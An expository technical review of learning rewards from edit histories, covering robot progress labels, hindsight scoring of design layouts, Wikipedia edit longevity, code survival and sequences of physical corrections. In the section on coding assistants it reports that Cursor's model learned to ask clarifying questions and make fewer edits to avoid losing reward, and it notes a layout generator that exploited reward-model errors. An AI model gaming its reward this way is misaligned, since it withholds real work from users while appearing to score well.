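In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to stalls and to losses the robot never repairs. If a cup slips back onto the table, it's hard to say how much progress the robot has kept, but it is clearly less than before. They added such comparisons to ordinary time labels and trained simulated robots on four tasks. Success averaged 36.7% over training, compared with 19.6% for time labels alone. Adding preferences between whole attempts instead gave 19.4%, which suggests the improvement came from knowing where progress had fallen.

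Nie and colleagues also trained a model on the comparisons alone, without time labels. It satisfied 58.9% of held-out comparisons, against 54.5% for the combined model and 41.6% for time labels alone. But its scores typically varied by only 0.002 within a video, which made them almost useless as rewards. Time labels are therefore worth keeping for their rough overall scale, even where they get local changes wrong. The extra annotation can also be quick. On real robots, marking the events in five imperfect attempts took about one minute per task.

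Detecting failure and recovery remains difficult for models that track steady progress well. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that plays successful videos forwards and then backwards, and compares attempts in which the robot ignores an error, repairs it, or tries to repair it and fails. The benchmark was used to test 17 models without giving them examples of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.0 for tracking progress but 12.8 for failure and recovery, where the best score by any model was 15.6. The recovery test is strict because it credits an attempt only if the model's scores move in the right direction at every stage.

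Playing a design history backwards would reveal little about a reward model that scores one screen at a time, because the order doesn't affect its scores. A better test would be to have designers compare the screens before and after a reverted edit, then check whether the model's scores match their judgments. If designers compare only screens that are far apart in the history, a reward model could get nearly all the pairs right and still make the kind of mistake that Qin and colleagues found in Robometer.

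## Scoring versions and edits by what came later

From time order alone, a learner can infer only which version came first. Once a session is over, it can also use the screen the designer settled on to grade everything before it. A label based on later parts of the history is a hindsight label. Xie and colleagues used hindsight to score each version of an app screen by how much work it still needed. Since at least 2007, Wikipedia researchers have used it to score each edit by how much of it lasted. Either score can fall as well as rise, so neither approach has to assume that every step is an improvement.

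### Distance to the finished screen

Xie and colleagues named their method RARE, for revision-aware reward models. It assumes that a screen is good if it needs little further work. Their main measure of remaining work is the Chamfer distance, which can compare two sets of points even if one set is larger. For a draft $A$ and a finished layout $B$, one common form is

$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\min_{b \in B}\lVert a-b\rVert \;+\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\min_{a \in A}\lVert a-b\rVert$$

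where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of elements. The first term is the average gap from a draft element to its nearest finished one, and the second is the same in reverse.

Suppose every element has a single coordinate, and the finished layout has elements at 0 and 10.

| Draft | Average gap, draft to finished | Average gap, finished to draft | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 14} | 2 | 2 | 4 |
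| {0, 14, 30} | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| {0, 11} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose a designer starts with {0, 14}, adds an element at 30, deletes it, and then moves the element at 14 to 11. The four layouts score 4, 10, 4 and 1, so adding the element shows up as a temporary setback. Time order would label all three steps as improvements. It would also contradict itself when the designer goes back, because it would rank {0, 14} both below and above the layout with the extra element. The scores avoid this contradiction because {0, 14} gets the same score both times it appears.

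Xie and colleagues also tried a second label, the time the designer still needed to reach the finished screen. This time always falls during a session, so the label ranks each version above the one before it, which is the assumption that hindsight was supposed to replace. The two appearances of {0, 14} get different labels, and a model trained to minimise squared error predicts their average. Remaining time does add some information between sessions, since a draft that took twenty minutes to repair was probably worse than one that took two, but it also depends on how fast each designer works and whether they took breaks.

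The Chamfer distance also has flaws. Three identical buttons stacked at position 10 score the same as one, because each has a perfect match, so {0, 10, 10, 10} gets a distance of zero. If the calculation uses only positions, a button and a photo that have swapped places also score zero. An empty canvas has no score, because the finished elements have nothing to match.

### From distances to a better generator

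Xie and colleagues used 645 of the 836 revised layouts for training and 191 for evaluation. That is very little data for a reward model, so they first trained it on synthetic drafts. They damaged finished layouts by rescaling elements to between half and twice their size, shifting them by up to their own width and height, and randomly removing some and adding others. Since they knew the original layout, they could compute each draft's distance from it without asking a designer to repair the draft.

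The reward model trained for 2,000 steps on these synthetic drafts and then for 400 on real intermediate versions. Its input $z$ was PLay's compressed description of the layout. Its target was the Chamfer distance $d$ to the finished layout:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RARE}} = \big(r_\theta(z) - d\big)^2$$

averaged over all versions. They cut the network down to two layers to stop it memorising the training layouts. Random damage is a crude imitation of a designer at work, though. A designer who lines up four candidate buttons produces a tidy row, and the synthetic data would rarely contain one.

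Xie and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train PLay, which generates screens by cleaning up random noise in stages. They treated each stage as an action and rewarded only the finished output, with the reward set to minus the distance the reward model predicted. No designer had edited these new screens, so the prediction was in effect an estimate of how far a designer would have moved things. They trained only the last ten stages. When they trained earlier stages too, the generator began producing near-identical screens and exploiting errors in the reward model.

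They compared the results by FID (lower is closer), with finished layouts that the models had not seen as the reference set.

| Layouts | FID to designers' finished layouts |
|---|---|
| PLay before any of this training | 76.6 ± 0.3 |
| Reward: final version beats every earlier one | 72.4 ± 2.6 |
| Reward: remaining editing time | 70.1 ± 0.8 |
| Imitating the finished layouts, no reward model | 68.9 ± 0.6 |
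| Reward: Chamfer distance | 68.8 ± 0.5 |
| Other finished layouts by the designers | 63.1 ± 3.0 |

The Chamfer reward beat plain imitation by 0.1, which is well within the error, so the experiment is no evidence that RARE makes a better generator than training on the finished screens does. Both methods closed more than half of the gap between PLay and the designers.

The Chamfer reward's lead over the preference reward is larger, at 3.6, but the preference result has an error of 2.6, so this is only suggestive. Xie and colleagues think the preference model did worse because it treated all intermediate versions as equally bad, however late they came, which seems plausible. The same rule can also rank a screen the designer rejected above one the designer kept, as in the earlier example of screens A, B and C.

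A second measure in the paper, DocSim, scores how similar two sets of documents are, but it can't settle which repair method is best because it rates the broken screens above the repaired ones. PLay scored 0.31 before any of this training, while the designers' own finished layouts scored 0.16. Every model trained with a reward scored slightly higher than imitation did, at 0.27 to 0.31 compared with 0.26, but that doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better.

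In the samples Xie and colleagues examined, imitation produced screens of uneven quality that differed a lot from PLay's, while RARE's screens stayed close to PLay's and were slightly better. They report no ratings by designers. FID can't replace such ratings, because it measures closeness to the finished layouts, which is also what the reward model learned to predict. Three of the four RARE researchers then worked on the larger dataset with Li and colleagues, who dropped the reward model and trained directly on finished designs.

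### How much of an edit survives

A Wikipedia article never reaches a final version, so there is nothing to measure the distance to. Adler and de Alfaro (2007), in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, judged each edit by the versions that came soon afterwards. Suppose an edit turns version $S_{i-1}$ into $S_i$, and $S_j$ is some later version. Its edit longevity, as seen from $S_j$, is

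$$\text{longevity}(i,j) = \frac{d(S_{i-1}, S_j) - d(S_i, S_j)}{d(S_{i-1}, S_i)}$$

where $d$ is the edit distance, the amount of change in words needed to turn one version into the other. The numerator is how much closer the edit brought the article to $S_j$, and the denominator is the size of the edit. An edit that went entirely in the direction of the later version scores 1, and one that a later editor completely undid scores −1.

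In the following cases, the first editor adds a 20-word sentence to $S_0$, giving $S_1$, and another editor then produces $S_2$.

| What the second editor does | $d(S_0,S_2)$ | $d(S_1,S_2)$ | Longevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the sentence and adds 10 words elsewhere | 30 | 10 | (30 − 10)/20 = 1 |
| Rewrites the sentence in 20 different words | 20 | 10 | (20 − 10)/20 = 0.5 |
| Deletes the sentence | 0 | 20 | (0 − 20)/20 = −1 |

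The rewritten sentence gets a positive score even though none of its words survive, because Adler and de Alfaro counted a replaced word as half a change, so replacing 20 words counts as 10 changes. If they had counted 20 deletions plus 20 insertions, $d(S_1,S_2)$ would be 40 and the first editor would get −1, the same score as for a deleted sentence. They chose this rule so that people who write a rough first version get credit when others polish it.

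They averaged the longevity over the next three versions and called an edit short-lived if the average was −0.8 or lower.

Before any of this, they merged consecutive versions by the same author, keeping only the last, so that saving often would make no difference. Merging also means that the version right after an edit always comes from someone else, and it hides many experiments that authors reverted themselves. How many is hard to say, but *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) gives figures for beginners. Of 12,666 newcomer edits reverted within 48 hours, the newcomers had reverted 1,375 themselves, mostly tests and small mistakes. The study excluded both these edits and their reverts because no other editor had judged them.

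That rule would not work for the design logs. Each RARE history has a single author, so merging consecutive versions would leave only the draft and the finished screen. To score individual design edits by longevity, a researcher would have to accept designers as judges of their own earlier work.

### Checking survival against people's opinions

Adler and de Alfaro used longevity, along with the survival of newly added text, to give each author a reputation. An author's reputation rose when later editors kept the author's work and fell when they undid it, and it changed more if the later editor had a high reputation. They tuned the system on the Italian Wikipedia and tested it on the French one, with 4.8 million versions. Past survival predicted future survival. With anonymous users excluded and edits weighted by size, 5.7% of all edits were short-lived, compared with 23.9% of edits by low-reputation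 authors. Those authors accounted for 32% of the short-lived edits.

A much simpler measure of reputation, the number of edits an author had made, worked almost as well. By that measure, 21.6% of the edits by low-ranking authors were short-lived. Adler and de Alfaro warn that an edit count would stop working as soon as people knew it was being used, because they could raise their counts with pointless edits.

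Predicting whether an edit will survive differs from predicting its quality, so seven volunteers rated 680 edits to the Italian Wikipedia as good, neutral or bad. The table shows the ratings for short-lived edits.

| Author's reputation | Judged bad | Judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 66% | 19% |
| Higher | 16% | 68% |

When an established author's edit disappeared quickly, it was usually a good edit. Low-reputation authors made only 19% of the short-lived edits on the Italian Wikipedia, again excluding anonymous users. If the two rows are weighted by each group's share, about a quarter of the short-lived edits were bad and nearly 60% were good. A learner that treated every short-lived edit as bad writing would be wrong more often than right. Including anonymous edits would probably reduce this error, and the volunteers often disagreed with one another, but the error is too large to ignore.

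Adler and de Alfaro found ordinary reasons why good edits can score badly. News articles change as events unfold, so editors soon replace sentences that were correct when written. Editors add flags asking for clean-up and remove them when the work is done. Text moved to another article looks like deleted text. These errors vary with the type of content, which makes them more harmful to a preference learner than random errors, because a model could easily learn to score news content too low.

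### Predicting whether an edit will last

Longevity is available only after other people have had time to react. If a model could predict it, a new edit could get a score immediately. Yardım, Kristof and colleagues (2018), in *Can Who-Edits-What Predict Edit Survival?*, tried this without looking at the edit itself. They rescaled longevity to run from 0 to 1, averaged it over up to ten later versions, and treated each edit as a contest between an editor and an article:

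$$P(\text{edit survives}) = \sigma(s_u - d_i + b)$$

Here $s_u$ is the skill of editor $u$, $d_i$ is the difficulty of article $i$, and $b$ is a constant that reflects how often edits survive in general. The model is Bradley–Terry with an article in place of one of the competitors. A fuller version adds a term for how well the editor's interests match the article's subject.

They compared this with ORES, Wikipedia's edit-scoring service, which uses more than 80 features of the editor, the article and the text of the edit. The scores below measure how well each method identifies edits that did not survive. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores the fraction of edits in the data that did not survive.

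| Method | French Wikipedia | Turkish Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.131 | 0.168 |
| Editor's identity only | 0.313 | 0.410 |
| Editor and article, with matching interests | 0.413 | 0.503 |
| ORES | 0.453 | 0.552 |

Predicting from only who edited which article gave almost 90% of ORES's improvement over guessing. This is useful for moderators, who need to decide which edits to check first, but it is a problem for using survival to measure an edit's quality, because so much of what predicts survival lies outside the edit.

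Suppose $s_u + b = 1$ for some editor. Their edit survives with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$ on an easy article with $d_i = -1$, but only $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$ on a difficult one with $d_i = 2$. A writing system rewarded with this probability could raise its score by avoiding difficult articles, without writing any better. The model ranked the French article on Jesus among the hardest 0.05% to edit, and the one on nuclear power among the hardest 1%.

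Yardım and colleagues also applied the model to 619,419 patches for the Linux kernel. It scored 0.527, slightly higher than the 0.505 of a conventional classifier that used features of the patch and its author. The Linux label has an advantage over the Wikipedia one because maintainers normally review a patch before it gets into a release, while a Wikipedia edit goes live at once without required review.

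Later systems for Wikipedia still predict reverts. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) describes a model that reads the inserted, removed and changed text and outputs the probability that someone will revert the edit. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) does something similar for Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, and checks the result against a sample that experts labelled by hand. Hand labels can also distinguish vandalism from well-meant mistakes that break a rule, which reverts don't. *ORES* (2019) explains that volunteers who patrol Wikipedia make this distinction, and that labelling by hand made it possible to train separate models so that patrollers can look for one or the other.

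A stricter hindsight rule can also clean up the labels. *HelloFresh* (Franzmeyer, Shtedritski and colleagues, 2024) counted an edit as accepted only if its paragraph then stayed unchanged through at least $2 + L/10$ further edits to the article, where $L$ is the number of paragraphs in the article. For an article with 40 paragraphs, that means six edits. A reverted edit counted as rejected only if the paragraph stayed unchanged after the revert, and all other edits were discarded. This rule excludes edit wars, which would produce contradictory labels. It also excludes edits that a later editor effectively undid by rewriting the paragraph, which a search for exact reverts would miss.

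### Text that lasts because nobody checks it

An edit's survival is evidence of approval only if someone could have objected to it. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, tracked 1,181 citations of retracted scientific papers. Of these, 71.6% needed a correction, either because the journal retracted the paper after an editor cited it, or because the editor cited a retracted paper without saying so. These problem citations stayed in place for a median of 3.68 years. Under any of the rules above, most of them would have counted as successful edits.

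Editors removed citations to retracted papers, or added a warning, sooner if a bot had flagged them and later if the retracted paper had many academic citations. Both patterns suggest survival depended heavily on whether editors noticed a problem and felt able to challenge it. The rule Franzmeyer and colleagues used helps a little because it requires other people to have edited the article in the meantime, but those people may never have read the paragraph in question.

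In software, the connection between survival and quality is even weaker. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code written by people and AI coding agents to see how soon anyone changed them. They treat a change as neutral, because developers also modify good code to add features. For agent-written code, a file's size and recent history predicted changes better than the code itself. Predictions based on size and history ranked a changed file above an unchanged one 78% of the time, compared with 70% for predictions based on the code.

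The answer also depended on whether they counted lines or contributions. They give an example in which one of 100 contributions adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, while the other 99 add 10 lines each that nobody touches. In that example, 91% of the lines changed but only 1% of the contributions did. In their real data, agent-written code lasted longer than human-written code when every contribution had equal weight, but there was no significant difference when every line had equal weight.

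*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, ran 88 versions of the analysis. For Devin, an agent that works largely unsupervised, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects found that its code changed sooner than human code when each line was treated as independent, but only 3 did after allowing for lines in the same project changing together. A design log raises the same issue, because one abandoned idea can account for dozens of entries that all disappear at once.

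### Rewarding a system for edits that last

Companies that make coding assistants now routinely measure how much of the suggested code survives. GitHub originally tuned its Copilot assistant for how often programmers accepted its suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, this risked favouring large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so the company began to count the characters that programmers accepted and then kept. A new model raised that count by 20%.

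Counting kept characters can favor longer suggestions, because they have more characters to keep. GitHub reports that an early version of its reinforcement learning produced overlong suggestions with too many comments, which it had to penalize. It doesn't say which part of the reward was responsible, but counting kept characters may have contributed, because an unnecessary comment does no harm to a program and a busy programmer might well leave it in.

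The makers of the coding tool Cursor go further and train directly on users' reactions, sometimes releasing a new model every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that in a trial this raised the rate at which the model's edits stayed in the user's code by 2.28%. Because part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, the model learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward.

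Nothing like this happened with RARE, which always had to produce a complete screen. The risk arises when a system can choose not to edit. If it loses points for edits that people undo but not for leaving things unchanged, we should expect it to make too few edits.

### A mediocre ending

Scoring each version by its distance to the finished screen assumes that the finished screen is the best one. Suppose a designer's best layout was version 700, and the last hundred edits made it slightly worse. The last version still gets a perfect score and version 700 a worse one, and the log has no later versions that could correct the mistake. The RARE designers had no deadline and worked until they were satisfied, so this probably didn't happen often. In ordinary work, people often stop because they run out of time, so their last version may not be their best.

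One inexpensive check would be to show designers finished screens next to late versions from the same sessions, without saying which is which. If they prefer the finished screen only 60% of the time, distance to it isn't a reliable way to rank versions near the end. The check would be less informative about early versions, which are further from any reasonable ending.

A poor version does less lasting damage to the labels on Wikipedia than in a single designer's log. Later Wikipedia editors may repair it, and a researcher can recompute the scores from the newer versions. The designer's log has only one final version, so its scores can't be updated this way.

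### Good designs that are far from the chosen one

Most requests have more than one good answer. A restaurant app, for example, could show a list or a map. If the designer chooses the list, every version of the map scores badly, because the distance measures how much work it would take to reach that designer's list. Even a nearly finished map scores badly, though another designer might have needed only two more minutes to finish it.

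Pooling designers doesn't necessarily help. Suppose two designers repair the same draft, which has a single button at position 10. Both try it at 0 and at 20. One then settles on 0 and the other on 20, and either position looks fine. With one element, the Chamfer distance is twice the gap, which gives the following labels:

| Button position | Label from the first designer | Label from the second designer | Average |
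|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

A model that minimises squared error learns the average, so it rates the unrepaired draft as highly as either finished design. If only one designer in ten had chosen 20, the model would rate that position the worst of the three, with an average distance of 36, even though that designer thought it was the best. Scoring a version by its distance to the nearest of several finished designs would fix the problem in this example, but several designers would have to repair each draft, and their time is the most expensive part of the data.

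### Experiments that score badly

The extra element at 30 raised the Chamfer distance from 4 to 10. That is a fair judgement of the screen, because nobody would ship the cluttered version, but a less fair judgement of the designer, who may have needed to see the element there to know it was wrong. Step-by-step approval has the same ambiguity, and scoring in hindsight resolves it by judging the screen. This does little harm to a generator that produces whole screens, but a system that learns to edit step by step, as a designer does, would learn never to try anything it might have to remove.

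The longevity formula can be applied to individual design edits by using the Chamfer distance and treating the finished screen as the later version, but the scores can then fall outside the range from −1 to 1. The numerator has the same form as the potential-based reward described earlier, with minus the distance as the potential, so adding an element and removing it again cancel out. Dividing by the size of the edit keeps the score between −1 and 1 only if going through an intermediate version is never shorter than going directly, and Chamfer distance does not guarantee this. For example, the Chamfer distance between {0, 14} and {0, 14, 30} is 5.33. If adding the element increases the distance to the finished screen from 4 to 10, the edit scores $(4-10)/5.33 \approx -1.13$. Adler and de Alfaro tested their own distance on Wikipedia and found that the condition held to within about one word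 for well over 99% of triples of versions.

How far ahead to look matters more in design than on Wikipedia. *Individual focus and knowledge contribution* (2010) found a correlation above 0.97 between the number of a contributor's new words that survived five revisions and the number that survived to the article's latest version. Some of that correlation is inevitable because people who write a lot have high counts on both measures. Still, bad edits to Wikipedia often disappear quickly, so many of them can be caught after a short wait.

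Experiments in a design log can last for hundreds of edits. For example, a designer might spend 40 steps adding to a map without removing anything, then restore the old screen in one step. If we judge each step by the next three versions, the first 37 get the top score of 1 because the map is still there three versions later. The 38th scores about 0.33, the 39th about −0.33, and only the 40th gets −1. If we judge them by the finished screen instead, all 40 steps score −1, including whichever ones showed the designer that a map wouldn't work.

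## Reading corrections as one connected sequence

Hindsight labels still score each edit separately, even if the edit makes sense only together with the next one, as when swapping a button and a photo. People who correct robots by hand also make linked changes. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) proposed scoring the whole series of corrections together.

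In their main example, two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards a wet part of the table. A person wants the arms to move the bag to the dry side without squeezing or stretching it. But the person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push changes the distance between the arms and squeezes the bag. Pushing the other arm then restores the bag's shape. A learner that considers only the first push will conclude that the person doesn't care about the bag.

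### Why earlier methods read each push alone

Reading pushes separately keeps the mathematics simple. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, gave the robot a reward of the form $R(\xi,\theta) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$. Here $\xi$ is a trajectory (the path the robot plans to follow), $\Phi$ measures features of it, such as height above the table, and $\theta$ holds the weight the person puts on each feature. They assumed that corrections are conditionally independent, meaning that for a person with given weights, one push has no bearing on the next. They also assumed that every push improves on the robot's plan, which is the robot version of "later is better". These assumptions lead to a short update rule:

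$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\big[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big]$$

where $\xi_R$ is the robot's plan, $\xi_H$ is the plan after the push has bent it, and $\eta$ is a step size. In the grocery example, the first push increases squeezing, so the weight on squeezing goes up. The robot replans with that weight and may now squeeze the bag on purpose. The second push lowers the weight again, but only after the robot has acted on it.

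Losey and colleagues knew that a push can have side effects, such as accidentally tilting a coffee cup while moving it closer to the table. In one version of their method, each push therefore changes only the weight for the feature it altered most. This would protect the grocery bag if the push redirected the arm a long way and squeezed the bag slightly, but not if the squeeze were the larger change. Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, instead train an extra term for the update rule, using simulated people whose pushes are noisy or biased. This makes the rule more tolerant of bad pushes, but it still doesn't connect one push with the next.

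### Three scores for the same pushes

Li, Canberk and colleagues convert each push into a trajectory by bending the current plan in the direction of the force. After $K$ pushes there are $K$ trajectories, $\xi^1$ to $\xi^K$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate set of weights:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{pushes}) \propto P(\theta)\,P(\xi^1,\dots,\xi^K \mid \theta)$$

They compared three versions of the last factor. Each of the following still has to be divided by a constant that depends on $\theta$.

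- Independent corrections: $\displaystyle\prod_{i=1}^{K} \exp\big(R(\xi^i,\theta) - \gamma\lVert \xi^i - \xi_R^i\rVert^2\big)$
- Final result only: $\exp\big(R(\xi^K,\theta) - \gamma\lVert \xi^K - \xi_R^0\rVert^2\big)$
- Whole sequence: $\exp(D)$, with $D = \displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha^{K-i}R(\xi^i,\theta) - \gamma\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert a^i\rVert^2$

Here $\xi_R^i$ is the robot's plan before push $i$, $\xi_R^0$ is its original plan, $a^i$ is the force of the push, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily effort is penalized. The discount $\alpha$ makes earlier trajectories count for less, so a temporary squeeze lowers $D$, but a good final trajectory can make up for it. Li, Canberk and colleagues kept the intermediate trajectories in the score because people won't crush the groceries just to finish in fewer pushes.

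Without the dividing constant, the preference that is easiest to satisfy would tend to win. Someone who cares about nothing except reaching the table would score almost any sequence highly. The constant corrects for this by adding up $\exp(D)$ over every sequence the person could have given. That sum is too large to compute, so they replace it with its biggest term:

$$P(\xi^1,\dots,\xi^K \mid \theta) \approx \exp\big(D - D^*(\theta)\big)$$

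$D^*(\theta)$ is the best score a person with weights $\theta$ could achieve in $K$ pushes. A preference is plausible if the person's actual pushes score nearly that well under it. The gap $D^* - D$ resembles regret, but it covers the whole series of pushes instead of a single judgement.

A small example shows how the three scores can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the bag is heading for the wrong place, and any person loses 6 points if it ends up there. A careful person also loses 7 points if the arms squeeze the bag for the whole journey, while a careless person loses nothing for squeezing. Each push subtracts 1 point, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The person redirects one arm and, a moment later, the other. The bag ends up in the right place, but the arms squeeze it briefly between the pushes, so a careful person loses 2 points.

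| Learner | Shortfall if the person is careful | Shortfall if the person is careless | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 1 | 73% careless |
| Final only | 2 | 1 | 73% careless |
| Sequence | 0 | 1 | 73% careful |

The first push is the problem for the independent learner, because it takes a careful person from −6 to −8, which is 2 points worse than doing nothing. The final-only learner compares the result with a path in which both arms turn at once. The careful person would have scored 2 points higher on that path, but nobody pushing one arm at a time could have produced it. The sequence learner compares the pushes only with others the person could have made. A careful person scores $0.5 \times (-7) - 2 - 2 = -7.5$, and no other pair of pushes does better. A careless person would have stopped after the first push and scored one point higher.

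The sequence learner is correct about this only after the second push. After one push, its formula is nearly the same as the independent one, and it would estimate an 88% chance that the person is careless.

### Computing the best sequence in advance

Finding $D^*$ means choosing both when to push and how hard. The times are discrete and the forces are continuous, so no standard method handles both well. Li, Canberk and colleagues randomly sample many sets of push times, use gradients to find good forces for each set, and keep the highest score.

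The search needs only the robot's original plan and a candidate $\theta$, so it can run before the task starts, and the robot stores one value of $D^*$ for each candidate. While the person is pushing, the robot only has to compute $D$ and look up the stored values. If the search misses the best sequence, $D^*$ is too low and that candidate looks too likely. The error would be revealed if a person's corrections scored above the stored $D^*$.

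### What the two user studies found

Li, Canberk and colleagues first tested the method in a web browser, where 15 participants steered simulated robots with the arrow keys. With a single robot, the final-only learner was about as accurate as the sequence learner, because people could fix the path almost completely. With two robots that had to stay in formation, the final-only learner was much less accurate than the sequence learner.

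Nine other people then pushed real robot arms carrying a grocery bag, for five episodes each. The learner had to pick the right preference from three candidates.

| Learner | Accuracy | Equivalent number of episodes, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 82.2% ± 22.0 | 37 |
| Final only | 53.3% ± 13.3 | 24 |
| Independent | 31.1% ± 27.0 | 14 |

Guessing would get 33%, so the independent learner had learned nothing useful about which preference was right. It sometimes favoured the right candidate at first, then switched away from it as more pushes came in. If the spreads are standard deviations across participants, as they appear to be, the sequence learner's lead over each of the others is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with nine people.

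The design of the study is a bigger concern than its size. The experimenters assigned the preferences, explained them, and demonstrated a path that satisfied them. They also told participants to use as little effort as possible, which is what the sequence score assumes people do. The right answer was always among the three candidates. People with their own goals may push less efficiently and may want something that isn't among the candidates.

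### Later work on corrections

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a conceptual framework, recommends treating successive pieces of feedback as interdependent. Several recent methods use more context than the correction itself, but mostly to learn from the moments around a single intervention, and they don't score several corrections together.

*MILE* (2025) models people as more likely to intervene when the action they have in mind is worth much more than what they expect the robot to do. This could link corrections indirectly, because the robot's response to one correction may change what the person expects next. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that knowing when a person intervened made it easier to infer their goal early in the correction, but added little once the point where they let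 go of the arm was known.

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turned the robot behaviour leading up to each correction into preference pairs. They used 876 corrections from 120 people who watched a robot arm pick up and place objects. One model assumed that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in. Another allowed it to improve up to some unknown moment and then get worse. They measured the error in each model's estimate of the goal and how well the model predicted the time left before the correction.

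| Assumption before the correction | Pairs used | Goal mismatch | Average timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | Neighbouring moments | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Steady decline | All moments | 0.216 | 1.14 s |
| Rise, then decline | Neighbouring moments | 0.239 | 1.11 s |
| Rise, then decline | All moments | 0.500 | 1.20 s |

The more flexible assumption did worse, perhaps because the model had to estimate where each peak was. Neighbouring pairs did better than pairs from any two moments, though for steady decline the difference in goal mismatch was within the error. The random-walk example suggested the opposite for design logs. A robot that is going wrong probably gets worse fairly smoothly over a few seconds, whereas the quality of a design goes up and down as it is edited. When Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the order of each model's value estimates, timing predictions got worse for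 five of the six models in their main comparison, so the order carried information. They have not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) instead applies each correction to predicted future states. When a person takes over, the method predicts where the robot would have gone and assumes that the person's action would also be better than the robot's at each of those states. One intervention then yields several preference pairs, which saves effort if the correction is good on its own. In the grocery bag example, however, the method could repeat the misreading of the first push in several pairs.

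### Applying the sequence score to design edits

A design session is much longer than a few pushes, so the discount is hard to set. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a version 50 edits before the end has 0.5% of the final screen's weight, so most of the session barely affects the score. For a version 400 edits back to count half as much as the final screen, $\alpha$ has to be about 0.998. In an average log of 889 edits, the final screen would then have only about 1/450 of the total weight. Scoring design decisions would make more sense than scoring log entries. With about 35 decisions and $\alpha = 0.9$, the final screen would have about a tenth of the total weight, and early decisions would still count a little.

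The learner also needs features. Four were enough for the grocery bag: reaching the goal, keeping the bag's shape, avoiding nearby objects, and taking a short path. A screen would need measures of alignment, overlap, spacing, and whether the content suits the request. Even ten features with three possible weights each give 59,049 candidate preferences. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) avoid hand-made features by training a network to score a person's input above slightly altered copies of it. For screens, the altered copies could have a few boxes out of place. But a half-finished screen may not be better than its altered copies, so this training works best for versions the designer meant to keep.

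Squaring the force makes sense as a measure of effort for a heavy robot arm, but dragging a box twice as far takes a designer hardly any more work. Time or the number of operations would be a better measure for designers, with an undo counting as very little effort however much it reverses.

The search for $D^*$ is probably the hardest part to transfer. A screen with 16 elements on a 36 by 64 grid has nearly 37,000 ways to move one element and over a billion ways to make two moves. Gradients can't help decide whether to add or delete something. The stored values also depend on the starting point, so every new draft would need its own search.

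Designers don't find the best sequence either. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model people who plan a few steps, carry them out, and then plan again. In one of their puzzles, someone looking for a gem picks up a key, finds that another is needed, and goes back for it. A standard model that treats departures from the best move as random noise gave too much weight to the wrong gem even after the person turned back, because it assigned a fairly high probability to undoing a move whatever the goal. The planning model treated turning back as evidence of a new plan. Across ten such paths, its guesses correlated at 0.89 with those of eight human observers, compared with 0.51 for the standard model.

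That approach could suit a designer who starts moving boxes and then notices that a heading won't fit. But the puzzles had only 3 to 20 possible goals, all known in advance, and a request for a dating screen has far more acceptable results.

### Edits made only to learn something

The sequence score does not account for edits made as experiments. Suppose a designer adds a photo, looks at it, and deletes it. A photo is worth +1 to a designer who likes it, −1 to one who dislikes it, and 0 to one who is indifferent. Each edit has a penalty of 0.1, and $\alpha = 0.5$.

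| Designer's view of the photo | Score for adding and deleting it | Best possible score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Indifferent | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Dislikes it | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The learner would infer that the designer is probably indifferent to the photo, even though the designer has just looked at it and rejected it. The formula assumes that people know what they want from the start, so it treats adding a photo they dislike as a mistake.

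One remedy is to add a reward for information:

$$D' = D + \kappa \sum_{i=1}^{K} I_i$$

where $I_i$ is how much edit $i$ reduces the designer's uncertainty about what they want, and $\kappa$ is how much they value that. The best possible score has to include the new term as well. The danger is that if $\kappa$ is large, almost any strange edit can pass for an experiment. Comments from the designer would help to limit this, and so might timing, since someone who pauses before deleting a photo has probably been judging it.

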